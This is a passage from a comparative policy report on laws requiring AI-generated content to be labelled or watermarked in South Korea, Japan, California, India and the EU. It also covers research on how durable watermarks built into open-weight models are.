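How a company has to label AI-generated content depends on where the content goes, according to *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* on the news site asiae.co.kr. While the content stays inside the service, the company has a lot of freedom, and an on-screen notice can be enough. Once a user can download or share the content, the company must label the file itself, with either a label that people can see or hear or a machine-readable mark. If it chooses the machine-readable mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Deepfakes need a label that people can recognise.

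In South Korea, the provider has to add the visible notice before the uploader gets the file, which fills the gap left by the EU's exemption for private uploaders. The uploader can still crop the notice out, though, and the Act doesn't require her or the platform to replace it.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, far below the EU's €15 million, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Start-ups still worry about the duty. 정주연 (2026), a researcher at the Korean organisation Startup Alliance, writes in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* that the industry broadly supports the aim but doubts whether labels will last once content spreads. It is also unclear who is responsible when several companies contribute to a service, or what counts as AI output when someone uses AI only to edit or convert their own work. 정주연 fears that companies will comply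 formally while users gain little protection.

### The three clips under Japanese rules

Clip A reaches the platform with its mark intact, but Japanese law didn't require the provider to add the mark and doesn't require the platform to read it. The woman who posts the clip has no duty to label it. If the politician asks a designated platform to remove the clip as defamatory, the platform must investigate the request, and the mark would make it easy to confirm that the clip is fake.

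The law treats clip B the same way. Removing the mark isn't an offence in itself, though it would be in China, and the provider had no duty to make the mark last. Clip C never had a mark, and the politician can make the same complaint. But for clips B and C, the platform has to decide without a mark whether the video is fake, and it may need more than seven days to be sure.

If she posts any of the clips during an election after March 2027, she will have to label it. The platform's duties will depend on the government's guidelines. The threat of prosecution may matter more to her than the labelling rule, because Japanese election law already makes it a crime to publish false facts about a candidate to stop that person from being elected. That law applies to all three clips, however she made them, but the police have to find her and prove her intent, and by then the election may be over.

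In South Korea, the provider would have put a visible notice on clips A and B before she received them. A viewer of clip A would therefore know it is AI-generated even if the platform did nothing.

### Do companies follow voluntary rules?

The ministries give two main reasons for relying on guidance. Legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed obligations might hold back innovation, which Japan wants partly because its workforce is shrinking. The first reason is fairly strong for watermarks. A law requiring text watermarks today would mandate something that a paraphrase can remove, while the ministries can revise their guidelines whenever the techniques improve. The EU has dealt with the same problem by putting the techniques in a voluntary code and only the basic duty in the law, so Japan could adopt a duty and still keep this flexibility.

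The ministries also warn that a company may lose business opportunities if society considers its efforts insufficient. That risk might influence a well-known developer, but the users of a small image app are unlikely to know whether it marks its pictures, and some may prefer that it doesn't.

The best evidence comes from outside Japan. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested image systems before the EU's duty began, and their results suggest that companies with their own model often mark its output voluntarily, while most others don't. Platforms missed most of the AI posts in Indicator's 2025 audit, and their best results came after the European and Californian deadlines.

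Japan also benefits from other countries' laws. Japanese users get Anthropic's text watermark, for example, although the company introduced it for the EU. An app available only in Japan has no such reason to add a mark, and a global company could limit its marks to the countries that require them.

The Japanese government no longer thinks that guidance is enough for every risk. On 18 November 2026, a working group proposed binding safety and reporting duties for providers of powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. According to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), on the Japanese news site jpjj.jp, these duties would also apply to foreign companies, with penalties only for those that fail to report or that disobey an order. Nine days later, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill to amend the AI Promotion Act, and the cabinet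 hopes to send the bill to parliament soon, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The reported duties do not include labelling AI output.

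## California and India: laws that give platforms duties of their own

California and India both require platforms to help identify AI content. Japan leaves this to guidance, and the EU's AI Act only encourages it. From January 2027, large platforms in California will have to read the marks in the files they receive and show viewers what they find. Since February 2026, large social networks in India have had to ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and check their answers.

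### Which generators California covers

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 as Senate Bill (SB) 942 and has since rewritten much of it. In 2025, Assembly Bill (AB) 853 added duties for platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers. SB 1000 and AB 2713 became law on 30 September 2026, so guides written before then are partly out of date.

The original act, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), applied to companies whose generator had more than a million monthly visitors or users. They had to offer a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and let users add a visible one. AB 853 postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began. The act doesn't require marks in text, so it doesn't oblige Anthropic to watermark Claude's prose.

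SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold. Anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that Californians can use is now a provider (text of SB 1000 in CalMatters, 2026). The law also ended an exemption for film, television and streaming services, keeping it only for video games (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

The change should extend the law to many of the small image apps whose pictures Rijsbosch and colleagues found unmarked. The companies that supply their models must also mark whatever their systems create, including pictures that a customer's app requests through an API. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted an exemption for sales to businesses. It objected that providers would be liable for content they neither know about nor control, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's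 *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The final law has no such exemption. The objection is weak where the pictures come from the provider's own servers, because a provider can mark a picture without knowing what it shows. It is stronger where customers run their own copy of the model and can change it.

Under the original act, a provider had to revoke the licence of a customer who removed the marking function. Under SB 1000, a provider that learns an identifiable customer's version no longer complies has 72 hours to either end the licence or send a warning. A warned customer has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the customer fails to do so, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. An unmarked generator could therefore stay online for a week after the provider discovers it, and providers have no duty to look for such changes.

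### What the hidden disclosure contains

The hidden disclosure must name the provider and the system version, give the date and time, and include a unique identifier. SB 1000 added a statement of whether the system created or altered the content, which would help a platform avoid repeating Meta's "Made with AI" mistake. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. Minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and colour correction need no disclosure.

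SB 1000 also requires generators' marks to follow widely recognised industry standards, which is probably its most useful change. AB 853 required platforms to read marks only if they followed such standards, but generators could still use any kind. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942 and SB 1000, warned that platforms would ignore the other marks and viewers would never learn of them.

The unique identifier raises the same worry as China's file numbers, since a provider could match it to an account in its own records. The act does limit what outsiders can see, because the provider's free checking tool may not display personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has agreed.

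That tool has to accept a file or a link and show any origin data it finds. People must be able to use it without visiting the provider's website, for example through an API, so a platform could build it into its upload process. Providers may limit access to prevent malicious use, and they may send people to a compliant tool run by someone else. Several providers could share such a tool, which should help the large ones that had no public detector when Indicator and WITNESS looked in August.

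SB 1000 dropped the visible disclosure. Becker argued that visible labels imply that everything unlabeled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had sponsored AB 853, objected that a visible notice is the easiest way for people to see where content came from. That is true, but the original act let users choose whether to include the notice, and someone who wants to deceive would have left it out. Becker's argument also applies to the notices that platforms will soon show, since unmarked fakes won't have them.

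People with conditions such as ALS (a disease that can take away speech) use AI voices to talk, and Disability Rights California warned that a mark could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. The legislature gave systems designed mainly as assistive technology an exemption until 2029 and set a $50,000 penalty for providers that falsely claim it. But from 2029 the hidden disclosure has to state whether the system is assistive, and platforms that display that field will reveal the speaker's disability.

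### What platforms must find, show and keep

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) set the timetable for the other parties, and the later bills left it unchanged.

| Who | From | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generators | 2 August 2026 (all sizes since 30 September) | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free checking tool |
| Large platforms | 1 January 2027 | Find origin data, show it and not strip it |
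| Sites that host models for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer a generator that adds no disclosure |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | 1 January 2028 | Mark recordings by default on new devices |

A large platform is a social network, file-sharing service, search engine or mass messaging service with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service counts as mass messaging if a user can reach more than 100 people at once. The two-million threshold is far below the 45 million users at which the EU's strictest platform rules begin. A music streaming service such as Deezer doesn't clearly fit any of the four types.

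AB 2713 contains the final wording of the platform's duties (CalMatters, 2026). The platform must detect whether a post has origin data and reliably indicate in its interface whether that data identifies the post as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a camera. It must make the name of the generator or camera clearly and conspicuously available, and let viewers inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download. The format of any download must make it hard to attach the data to unrelated content.

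The platform also may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. AB 853 applied this rule to content that users upload and the platform distributes, and AB 2713 extended it to content that people download. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the C2PA data. A platform that still strips it in January will need to show that keeping it wasn't feasible, which will be difficult because the C2PA standard provides a way to keep it.

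All these duties cover only data that complies or works with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". The act doesn't name one. C2PA's standard and the IPTC metadata field probably both qualify. If they do, Instagram can't keep ignoring C2PA data, and LinkedIn can't keep ignoring the IPTC field that Meta AI uses. SynthID's status is less clear because several large companies use it, but it is Google's technology and not a standards body's specification. A platform could therefore argue that it may ignore a SynthID watermark even when it has the software to read one.

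AB 2713 widened the duty in a way that may help when metadata is lost. AB 853 required platforms to look for data embedded in a file or attached to it. Platforms must now also look for data "otherwise associated with" the content, which might cover a manifest recovered from the provider's online repository. A court would have to decide whether a platform must search every repository it can reach.

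### Hosting sites and cameras

From January, model-hosting sites may not knowingly offer Californians the code or weights of a generator that doesn't add the required disclosures. This is the act's only duty aimed at models that people download and run themselves, and its effect depends heavily on what a site must know before it breaks the rule.

The committee's analysis of SB 1000 describes a plan in which California first labels AI content as fake, then labels much genuine content as real, and makes platforms display both labels. From 2028, new models of cameras, phones and voice recorders must record the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date by default, though owners can choose whether to include this information. The default matters because few people change settings. Apple's Reference Image, an optional mode on one phone, probably wouldn't meet this requirement for a phone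 first made for sale in 2028. Older devices don't have to be updated, so genuine videos without a mark will remain common for many years.

### Penalties and federal law

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for providers, platforms and camera makers, but that rule doesn't mention hosting sites. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty, so the politician in the test clips can't sue for it.

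If each day counts as one violation, a platform that ignored the act for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, that is 0.002%, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The same penalty could bankrupt a start-up with $2 million in turnover, and SB 1000 has just brought such companies within the act. The text is unclear on whether each unmarked file also counts as a violation. If it does, a platform that mishandled 1,000 files would owe $5 million, which would considerably strengthen the incentive to comply.

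The reported lawsuits concern other Californian laws, but they suggest how a challenge to this act might go. X challenged a law that required platforms to deal with election deepfakes, and in 2025 a federal court struck down significant parts of it because federal law took precedence, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports the trade group's argument that compulsory mental health warnings force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. xAI has challenged a law on disclosing training data. A district court refused to block that law, and the case is now before a federal appeals court.

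The platform duties in the AI Transparency Act seem easier to defend than the election law. A platform doesn't have to judge whether a video is deceptive, and the notice repeats information that a generator or camera wrote into the file. A court might still consider the notice compelled speech, though narrow and factual.

Congress could also intervene. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft by two members that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A platform's duty to display a mark has little to do with developing models, but a provider's duty to build marking into its system is closer. Such a law might therefore stop California from enforcing the provider's duty but not the platform's.

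### India's rules for generators

On 10 February 2026, India changed its IT Rules, which set out what online services must do to keep their legal protection, and the changes took effect ten days later. Freshfields (2026) warned that this left companies very little time to adjust. By contrast, California gave platforms more than a year after passing AB 853 before their duties began.

India's rules cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio, pictures or video created or altered by computer that seem real and that people could mistake for a real person or event. Text and unrealistic cartoons fall outside the definition. The day after issuing the rules, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) said that labels aren't needed for educational AI content or for technical changes that don't misrepresent anything, according to India TV (2026). The rules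 have no separate exception for satire.

The final rules are narrower than the October 2025 draft, which would have required a label covering at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of an audio recording. The label must now be prominent but has no minimum size. The definition is also narrower and leaves out routine and good-faith uses, a change Mondaq attributes to comments on the draft.

A service that lets people create synthetic content must use technical measures to stop them from making certain kinds, including sexual images made without consent, false documents, and depictions likely to deceive people about what a real person did or said. It must give all other synthetic content a clear visible label, or a spoken notice before audio, and embed permanent metadata where technically feasible. The metadata can include a unique identifier or information about the tool, and the service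 may not let users remove or hide the label or the metadata (SCC Online, 2026).

India requires the visible label that California has just given up. It also asks generators to refuse some requests, such as one for a deceptive video of a politician doing something that never happened, even if the video would be labeled. To do this, the service has to judge what a prompt is for, which is much harder than adding a mark.

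### Declare, verify, label

The strictest labelling duty applies to "significant social media intermediaries", social networks with at least five million registered users in India. Under Rule 4(1A), which the Indian government portal Vikaspedia summarises, such a network must do the following before it publishes a post:

1. ask the user to declare whether the content is synthetic;
2. use reasonable and appropriate technical measures to check the declaration, taking into account the content's nature, format and source;
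3. add a clear, prominent label if the declaration or the check confirms that the content is synthetic.

In 2024, California considered a similar bill, AB 3211, which would have required users to disclose synthetic content and platforms to label it (California Legislature, *Bill Text*). The bill never became law. Unlike India's rules, it would not have required platforms to check each user's declaration. The act California did pass requires nothing of uploaders.

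The rules set no accuracy standard for the checks, and Freshfields notes that it is unclear how much of the burden of detecting AI content falls on platforms. A platform might argue that reading metadata and running a modest detector is reasonable, but the government might disagree after a fake spreads. The wording also fits some posts badly, such as live broadcasts, which nobody can check before they go out.

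### How a platform can lose its safe harbour

India has no set fine for a missing label, but a service can lose its safe harbour under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act. It keeps that protection only if it exercises "due diligence" and follows the IT Rules. Under those rules, a large network fails to exercise due diligence if it knowingly allows or promotes unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it. A court can then hold the network responsible for the post.

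If the network loses the protection and the politician sues over a fake video, she still has to prove that it is defamatory or breaks some other law. But the network can no longer defend itself by saying that somebody else made the video. The cost depends on the post, and a company can't calculate it in advance as it can with California's penalty of $5,000 a day. It is also uncertain whether one careless decision affects only that post or counts as evidence of a wider failure.

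The rules also protect networks that remove too much, because a service keeps its safe harbour when it takes content down to comply with them, including with automated tools. A network has more to lose by leaving up a doubtful video, which could bring a lawsuit, than by deleting a genuine one, which would mostly annoy a user. The detector's mistakes will therefore tend to harm people who posted real footage, as they do in China.

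Short deadlines increase this pressure. A service has three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or a reasoned government notice, and two hours after a complaint about nudity, impersonation or morphed images. This speed greatly helps victims of sexual deepfakes. But a politician could also report a genuine, embarrassing recording as an impersonation, and the platform may not find out within two hours that it is real.

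A service that helps users make unlawful synthetic content may have no safe harbour to lose, because Section 79 protects services that carry other people's content, and a company whose model made the content may not be such a service. Making that company follow the labelling rules could require a different legal threat.

In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier attempt to use the safe harbour in this way. Under a 2023 amendment to the same IT Rules, platforms risked losing their protection if they left up posts that a government unit had called false. The 2026 rules are less vulnerable to legal challenge, since whether a video is synthetic is a narrower question than whether it is true. The ban on deceptive depictions is closer to the rule that the court rejected.

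The Indian government may also tighten its control through guidance. In March 2026 it proposed further changes to make services comply more strictly with its clarifications, advisories and directions, with comments due by 14 April (MeitY, *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders*, 2026). If advisories became binding, the ministry could define "reasonable" checks without amending the rules again.

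### Reading a mark or checking an answer

In California, a platform can meet its duty with software that checks whether a file has a standard mark, a test that gives nearly the same answer every time. The platform is not at fault if an unmarked fake gets through. In India, a platform has to check the claim of a user who ticks "not synthetic". It can start by reading marks, and a signed record from OpenAI would settle the matter. If a file has no mark, the platform has to judge from the content alone, which leads to some errors.

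Declarations make that detection harder to rely on. In the earlier example of a million posts a day, 1% of them AI-made, about 49% of the detector's flags were correct. If users declare half of the AI posts, the posts declared "not synthetic" consist of 990,000 human posts and 5,000 AI ones. The detector flags 9,900 of the human posts and 4,750 of the AI ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. If users declare 80% of the AI posts, the figure falls to 16%.

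The more honestly users declare their synthetic posts, the less reliable a flag on the remaining posts becomes. A platform could set a stricter threshold for flagging, and because the Indian rule mentions the content's source, it may also be able to focus on accounts that have lied before. It could also word the label as a suspicion, as China's platforms do, though the Indian rule seems to expect a plain statement that the content is synthetic.

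Testers could check compliance fairly easily in both places. Repeating Rijsbosch and colleagues' September upload test in California after 1 January would show whether platforms are meeting the new duty. A test in India would need AI-generated files without marks, testers who falsely declare that their uploads are not AI-generated, and genuine videos to measure how often platforms wrongly label them as AI-generated.

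### The three clips in California and India

In California, Clip A will carry a notice from January. The provider has to add a standard mark, and a platform with more than two million users has to find and show it, whatever the woman who posted the clip wants. The platform has no such duty until then. In India, the provider should have refused to make the video if it was likely to deceive people. If the provider made it anyway, the platform has to compare the woman's false declaration with the mark and label the clip. It would be hard to call the platform's checks reasonable if they missed a mark that free software can read. The politician can also ask for the clip to be removed as an impersonation, in which case a label may not be enough.

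For clip B, California requires almost nothing of the platform. If only the metadata is gone and a watermark remains, the platform's duty depends on whether the watermark follows a recognised standard or leads to a stored manifest. The act doesn't forbid the woman from removing the mark, since its ban on stripping applies to platforms. The provider is probably not liable either, because the mark only has to be as durable as is technically feasible. In India, the platform still has to check her declaration. If a reasonable detector misses the clip, the platform probably keeps its safe harbour until it learns of the fake, and then it has to act.

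Clip C never had a mark, so a Californian platform can lawfully show it without a notice. The site where she downloaded the model may have broken the law from January, but only if it knew that the model adds no disclosure. India's rules treat clip C like clip B. Of the laws described so far, only India's clearly requires a platform to look for signs of AI in an unmarked video, even though the platform has the least evidence of how the video was made.

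## Open-weight models: output that no provider is there to mark

The woman who made clip C ran the model on her own computer, so no company handled the clip before the platform received it. The rules for providers therefore applied to nobody when the clip was generated, which is when marking is easiest.

When a company hosts a model, it also runs the software that turns the model's scores into words or pixels, and it can add a watermark there. Someone who downloads the weights chooses that software herself. As Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenMarkX*, she can omit a marking step that is outside the model. Her output then has no mark, so she doesn't need the tools that people use to remove marks from commercial output.

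The developer also loses the means to correct a mistake. If Google finds a weakness in SynthID, it can change the watermark for all new Gemini output, and it can close the account of someone who abuses the service. The developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and those copies circulate even if the developer withdraws the model. California's deadlines for ending a customer's licence help only if the developer knows who the customer is.

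The image generator Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from 2022, came with a watermark, but separate code added it after the model had made the picture. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a user could remove the watermark by disabling a single line of code. An app maker who loaded the weights into different software could also lose it accidentally, which may be one reason so many small image apps produced unmarked pictures.

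### Building the mark into the model

Developers can avoid this weakness by changing the model so that all its output contains the mark. Meta's Stable Signature does this for images. Generators like Stable Diffusion first produce a compact version of a picture, which a part called the decoder expands to full size. Stable Signature retrains only the decoder, penalising it when its pictures look different from before or when a separate program can't read a chosen hidden message in them. The decoder gradually learns to put the message in every picture, so there is no extra line of code to disable.

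The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) treats Stable Signature as the most representative method of its kind. A developer could give each group of users a version with a different message to find out which group's copy made a picture. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* that further training could remove the mark from the model while preserving the visual quality of its pictures.

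Many people also combine an image model with adapters, small add-on files that make it produce a particular style. In *AuthenLoRA*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) report that existing watermarks for base models and adapters do not carry over to pictures made with an adapter. They trained the style and the watermark together, so that pictures in the new style contain the mark. This protects the adapter maker's copyright, but it depends on the maker wanting a mark.

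For text, a developer can train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model that writes with a green-list watermark like the one Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed. The student learns the teacher's preference for green words, so once the developer publishes it, it produces watermarked text in any software. Another method, GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the model's parameters, and its detector tests whether a text fits that noise.

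### What happens when users change the model

People usually modify open-weight models. They compress them to fit smaller computers, merge two models by averaging their parameters, or fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, call a mark durable if it survives such changes. They marked Llama-2-7B, a small text model from Meta, changed it in various ways, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages that the detectors identified as marked when set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

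| Change to the model | Green-list mark learned from a teacher | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 98% | 97% |
| Half the parameters set to zero | 100% | 97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compression does little harm to the mark because it aims to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning on general text nearly destroys the mark, leaving the detection rate close to the 5% at which a detector with these settings would flag unmarked texts. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage to the mark in ordinary prose, but weakened it more when the model wrote about mathematics. A company that adapts a model to its own subject may therefore lose the mark in the texts it plans to publish.

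Fine-tuning may remove the mark by accident. Xue and colleagues found that training a marked model on ordinary text, which mixes favoured and unfavoured words, made the mark much harder to detect, whereas training on marked text preserved it. Their method, OpenMark, lets the model and the detector adapt to each other during training and prepares the model for the kind of change that erases the mark. It detected 92% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%, with better text quality than the strongest earlier method. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, it still detected 70% at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with at most 48% for earlier methods. After 1,500 steps, these figures fell to 37% and 23%.

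Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) took a cheaper route in *OpenStamp*. They change only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. The new layer favours one of a fixed set of green lists, and the meaning of the text so far determines which one. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it tends to lead to the same list. The developer publishes the changed model, keeps the original private, and tests a text with

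score = (1/T) × Σ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability that the marked model gives token i, pᵢ is the probability from the original, and T is the number of tokens. If three tokens are 1.5, 1 and 1.2 times as likely under the marked model, the score is (0.41 + 0 + 0.18)/3, or about 0.2. Text from the marked model tends to have higher scores.

OpenStamp detected at least 99% of unaltered texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After another model paraphrased the texts, it detected 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B. Marking did not measurably lower either model's scores on three standard tests of ability. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, detection stayed at 100% for news-style text but fell to 70% for answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a chatbot.

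The score also has no fixed false positive rate. Its usual value for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so a threshold that works for news articles may produce more false positives on poems or legal notices. With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' count of green words, by contrast, a detector can calculate the odds that unmarked text would score as high by chance.

*MarkTune* (2025), which improves on GaussMark through extra training, reports more promising results, with detection and text quality close to those of watermarks that software adds during generation, and strong resistance to changes in the weights. An independent test of MarkTune and OpenMark under the conditions Gloaguen and colleagues used would show how much of the fine-tuning problem remains.

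Even a durable mark would leave gaps. OpenStamp doesn't work for a model whose original weights are already public, because anyone could compare them with the marked version and work out the difference. Its detector has to run the model on every text, and only the developer has both versions, so a platform would need to send posts to each developer separately. The text studies used fairly small models, and none of this work tested video, the format of the three clips.

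If the woman had made clip C with a video model that had a durable built-in mark, the platform could treat it like clip A. But she could choose an older model without one. Built-in marks would mostly affect output from people who don't care whether it is marked.

### Article 50 and the line between a model and a system

The EU's marking duty covers open-source AI systems but not the models inside them. The European Commission's July guidelines state that a free and open-source licence does not exempt an AI system from Article 50 (paragraph 23), but that someone who publishes open-source software, data or models that are not themselves AI systems has no duty under it (paragraph 24). The guidelines encourage model developers to build in marks but don't require it (paragraph 27). Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the final guidelines make this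 distinction more clearly than the draft did.

Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A folder of weights is therefore a model, but if someone packages the same weights with a desktop program that makes pictures from prompts, the result is a system, and whoever publishes it has to mark its output and provide a way to detect the mark. A developer can avoid this duty by publishing the weights and leaving the packaging to others. The makers of adapters also seem to fall outside Article 50, since paragraph 24 covers components for customising a system.

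Whoever builds a system on the model then becomes responsible. In an example from the guidelines, a company that modifies an existing generator, perhaps with new training data, and offers it under its own name also becomes the provider of the new system. If the training has erased a built-in mark, the company can't rely on the developer having included one.

In *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), Wilson Sonsini expects many companies that build on other firms' models to need their supplier's help with marking. A company that rents a model can ask for this help in its contract, but one that downloaded free weights may have no supplier to ask.

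The December 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice asked more of model developers than the final code does. It suggested that open-weight models contain marks encoded during training, according to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes the draft as seeking hard obligations for model developers that signed. The final code only encourages them to add marks, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the requirements for models as softened.

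This fits the wording of Article 50, which mentions only systems. It also fits the evidence, because a strict duty would have required marks that survive fine-tuning, which nobody could reliably make. Paragraph 83 of the guidelines states that the "state of the art" doesn't necessarily include research still at an experimental stage, and most built-in marks can fairly be described that way.

Still, the change gave up a chance to mark the output of many small image apps at once, since so many of them rely on the same two developers. A built-in mark that survived ordinary use would have been useful even if a determined user could remove it.

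The guidelines leave one other route, through the AI Act's stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers of these models have to reduce those risks, and paragraph 27 of the guidelines mentions marking as one measure this may include where appropriate. The Commission could therefore press the developer of a very capable open-weight model to add a mark, but it would have to justify this as a way to reduce that model's risks. Smaller image and video models may not fall into this category.

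When a private person runs the model at home, Article 50 doesn't bind anyone. The woman who made clip C doesn't offer the system to anyone, so she isn't a provider, and the exemption for personal use means she isn't a deployer either. Other laws still apply, so the politician can sue for defamation if she can find out who made the video. Otherwise the job of identifying the video as AI output falls to the platform, which has to rely on black-box detection.

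### Where deceptive content comes from

This gap matters a lot if most deceptive fakes come from open-weight models or apps that ignore the rules, and much less if most come from ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services. Studies of marking don't show where most deceptive fakes come from because they test what tools do, not what people make with them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found visible labels for deepfakes in only 8% of the 50 image systems they tested, but that figure counts each system equally, however many pictures it makes.

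Posts on social networks rarely reveal their source either. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes from the August 2026 search came from open-weight models.

Music gives better evidence of which tools people use in bad faith. Deezer finds tracks from Suno and Udio, both commercial services, more often than from any other generator. Judging by its figures on streaming fraud, many people acting in bad faith seem to use services like these. But a detector finds more tracks from the generators it recognises best, which may inflate the two services' share. Someone who wants royalties from bot streams also has less reason to hide the use of AI than someone who fakes a politician's speech.

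For images, the Grok case shows that harmful content does come from large commercial services, though one case can't show what proportion.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by collecting fakes that fact-checkers have exposed and running every public detector on the original uploads. The share with a readable mark would be the minimum share that came from services that mark their output. The rest would include clips like B and C, and only the providers' records could tell them apart.

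### Do labels make unlabelled fakes more convincing?

Labelling only the output of large services might help unlabelled fakes deceive people, even if those services produce most fakes, because viewers may conclude that only labelled content is AI-made. In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argue that a missing mark does not show that a person made something, since people can use open models to avoid marks. They would prefer voluntary origin records for all content, including human work, and separate laws against specific harms such as sexual deepfakes.

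The usual reply is that most AI output is ordinary and comes from people who make no effort to hide it. Labelling it prevents many honest misunderstandings and leaves platforms with fewer posts to examine. But it also makes a detector's flags on the remaining posts less reliable, as with India's user declarations.

Experiments give some support to the worry about unlabelled fakes. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research showing that credibility warnings modestly lower belief in disputed posts. When only some posts had a warning, people found the others more credible. This "implied truth effect" remained even after the researchers explained the labelling policy to participants, so telling viewers that a missing label proves nothing may not help much.

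Those experiments tested warnings about disputed content, but an AI label describes only how someone made a post. The effect might be weaker for AI labels, because a missing AI label doesn't imply that anybody checked the facts. It might be stronger for video, if viewers take a missing label to mean that a camera recorded the event.

In another experiment from the same paper, participants read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, presented as written by either a person or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social networks now contain a mix of human and AI writing, so people probably judge a post partly by the labels on the posts around it.

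AI labels affect how readers judge the posts that have them, though not always by much. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text with an AI label and half the same text without one. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes an experiment in which labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. Other experiments it reviews found no significant effect on credibility.

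A simple calculation shows when partial labelling does more good than harm. Suppose platforms label a share m of all fakes, and a label lowers belief in a fake by d percentage points. If the labels also raise belief in the unlabelled fakes by r points, average belief in fakes changes by

(1 − m)r − md

so labelling reduces deception overall if m is greater than r / (d + r). With d = 20 and r = 3, platforms need to label more than 13% of fakes. With r = 10, they need to label more than a third, which is about the share of deepfakes that had a label in the August search.

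The values of d and r are invented, but the result suggests that labelling most fakes is probably worthwhile even if the unlabelled ones gain some credibility, and that labelling only a few might do harm. The calculation also treats every fake as equally harmful. If the worst ones come mainly from people who choose open-weight models to avoid marks, platforms would need to label a larger share of the others to compensate. Most unlabelled videos are genuine, though, and viewers are right to trust those a little more.

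Some labels don't depend on a mark. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research comparing labels that state how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. Warnings about harm, with or without a statement of origin, did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation.

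Meta's "High Risk AI" label, which the Oversight Board wanted on the Haifa video, comes close to a combined label. A platform could warn that clip C is misleading without knowing which model made it, as long as someone established that the event never happened. For a video of a politician, checking her public schedule might establish that sooner than any detector could.

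## Assigning the duty: knowledge, cost and liability compared

Four of the five legal systems require providers to mark AI output. They differ mainly in what platforms must do with the marks and with unmarked content.

| | EU | China | Japan | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the content | Provider | Provider | Nobody | Provider | Provider |
| Read the mark | Nobody, but the provider must offer a detector | Platform | Nobody | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Large social networks, when they check declarations |
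| Show a label | Deployers, but not private users | Provider, platform and uploader | Nobody, except people who post during elections from March 2027 | Large platforms, from January 2027 | Provider and large social networks |
| Detect without a mark | Nobody | Platform must label what it notices | Nobody | Nobody | Large social networks, by reasonable means |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Warnings, orders to correct, personal penalties | None | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Loss of safe harbour |
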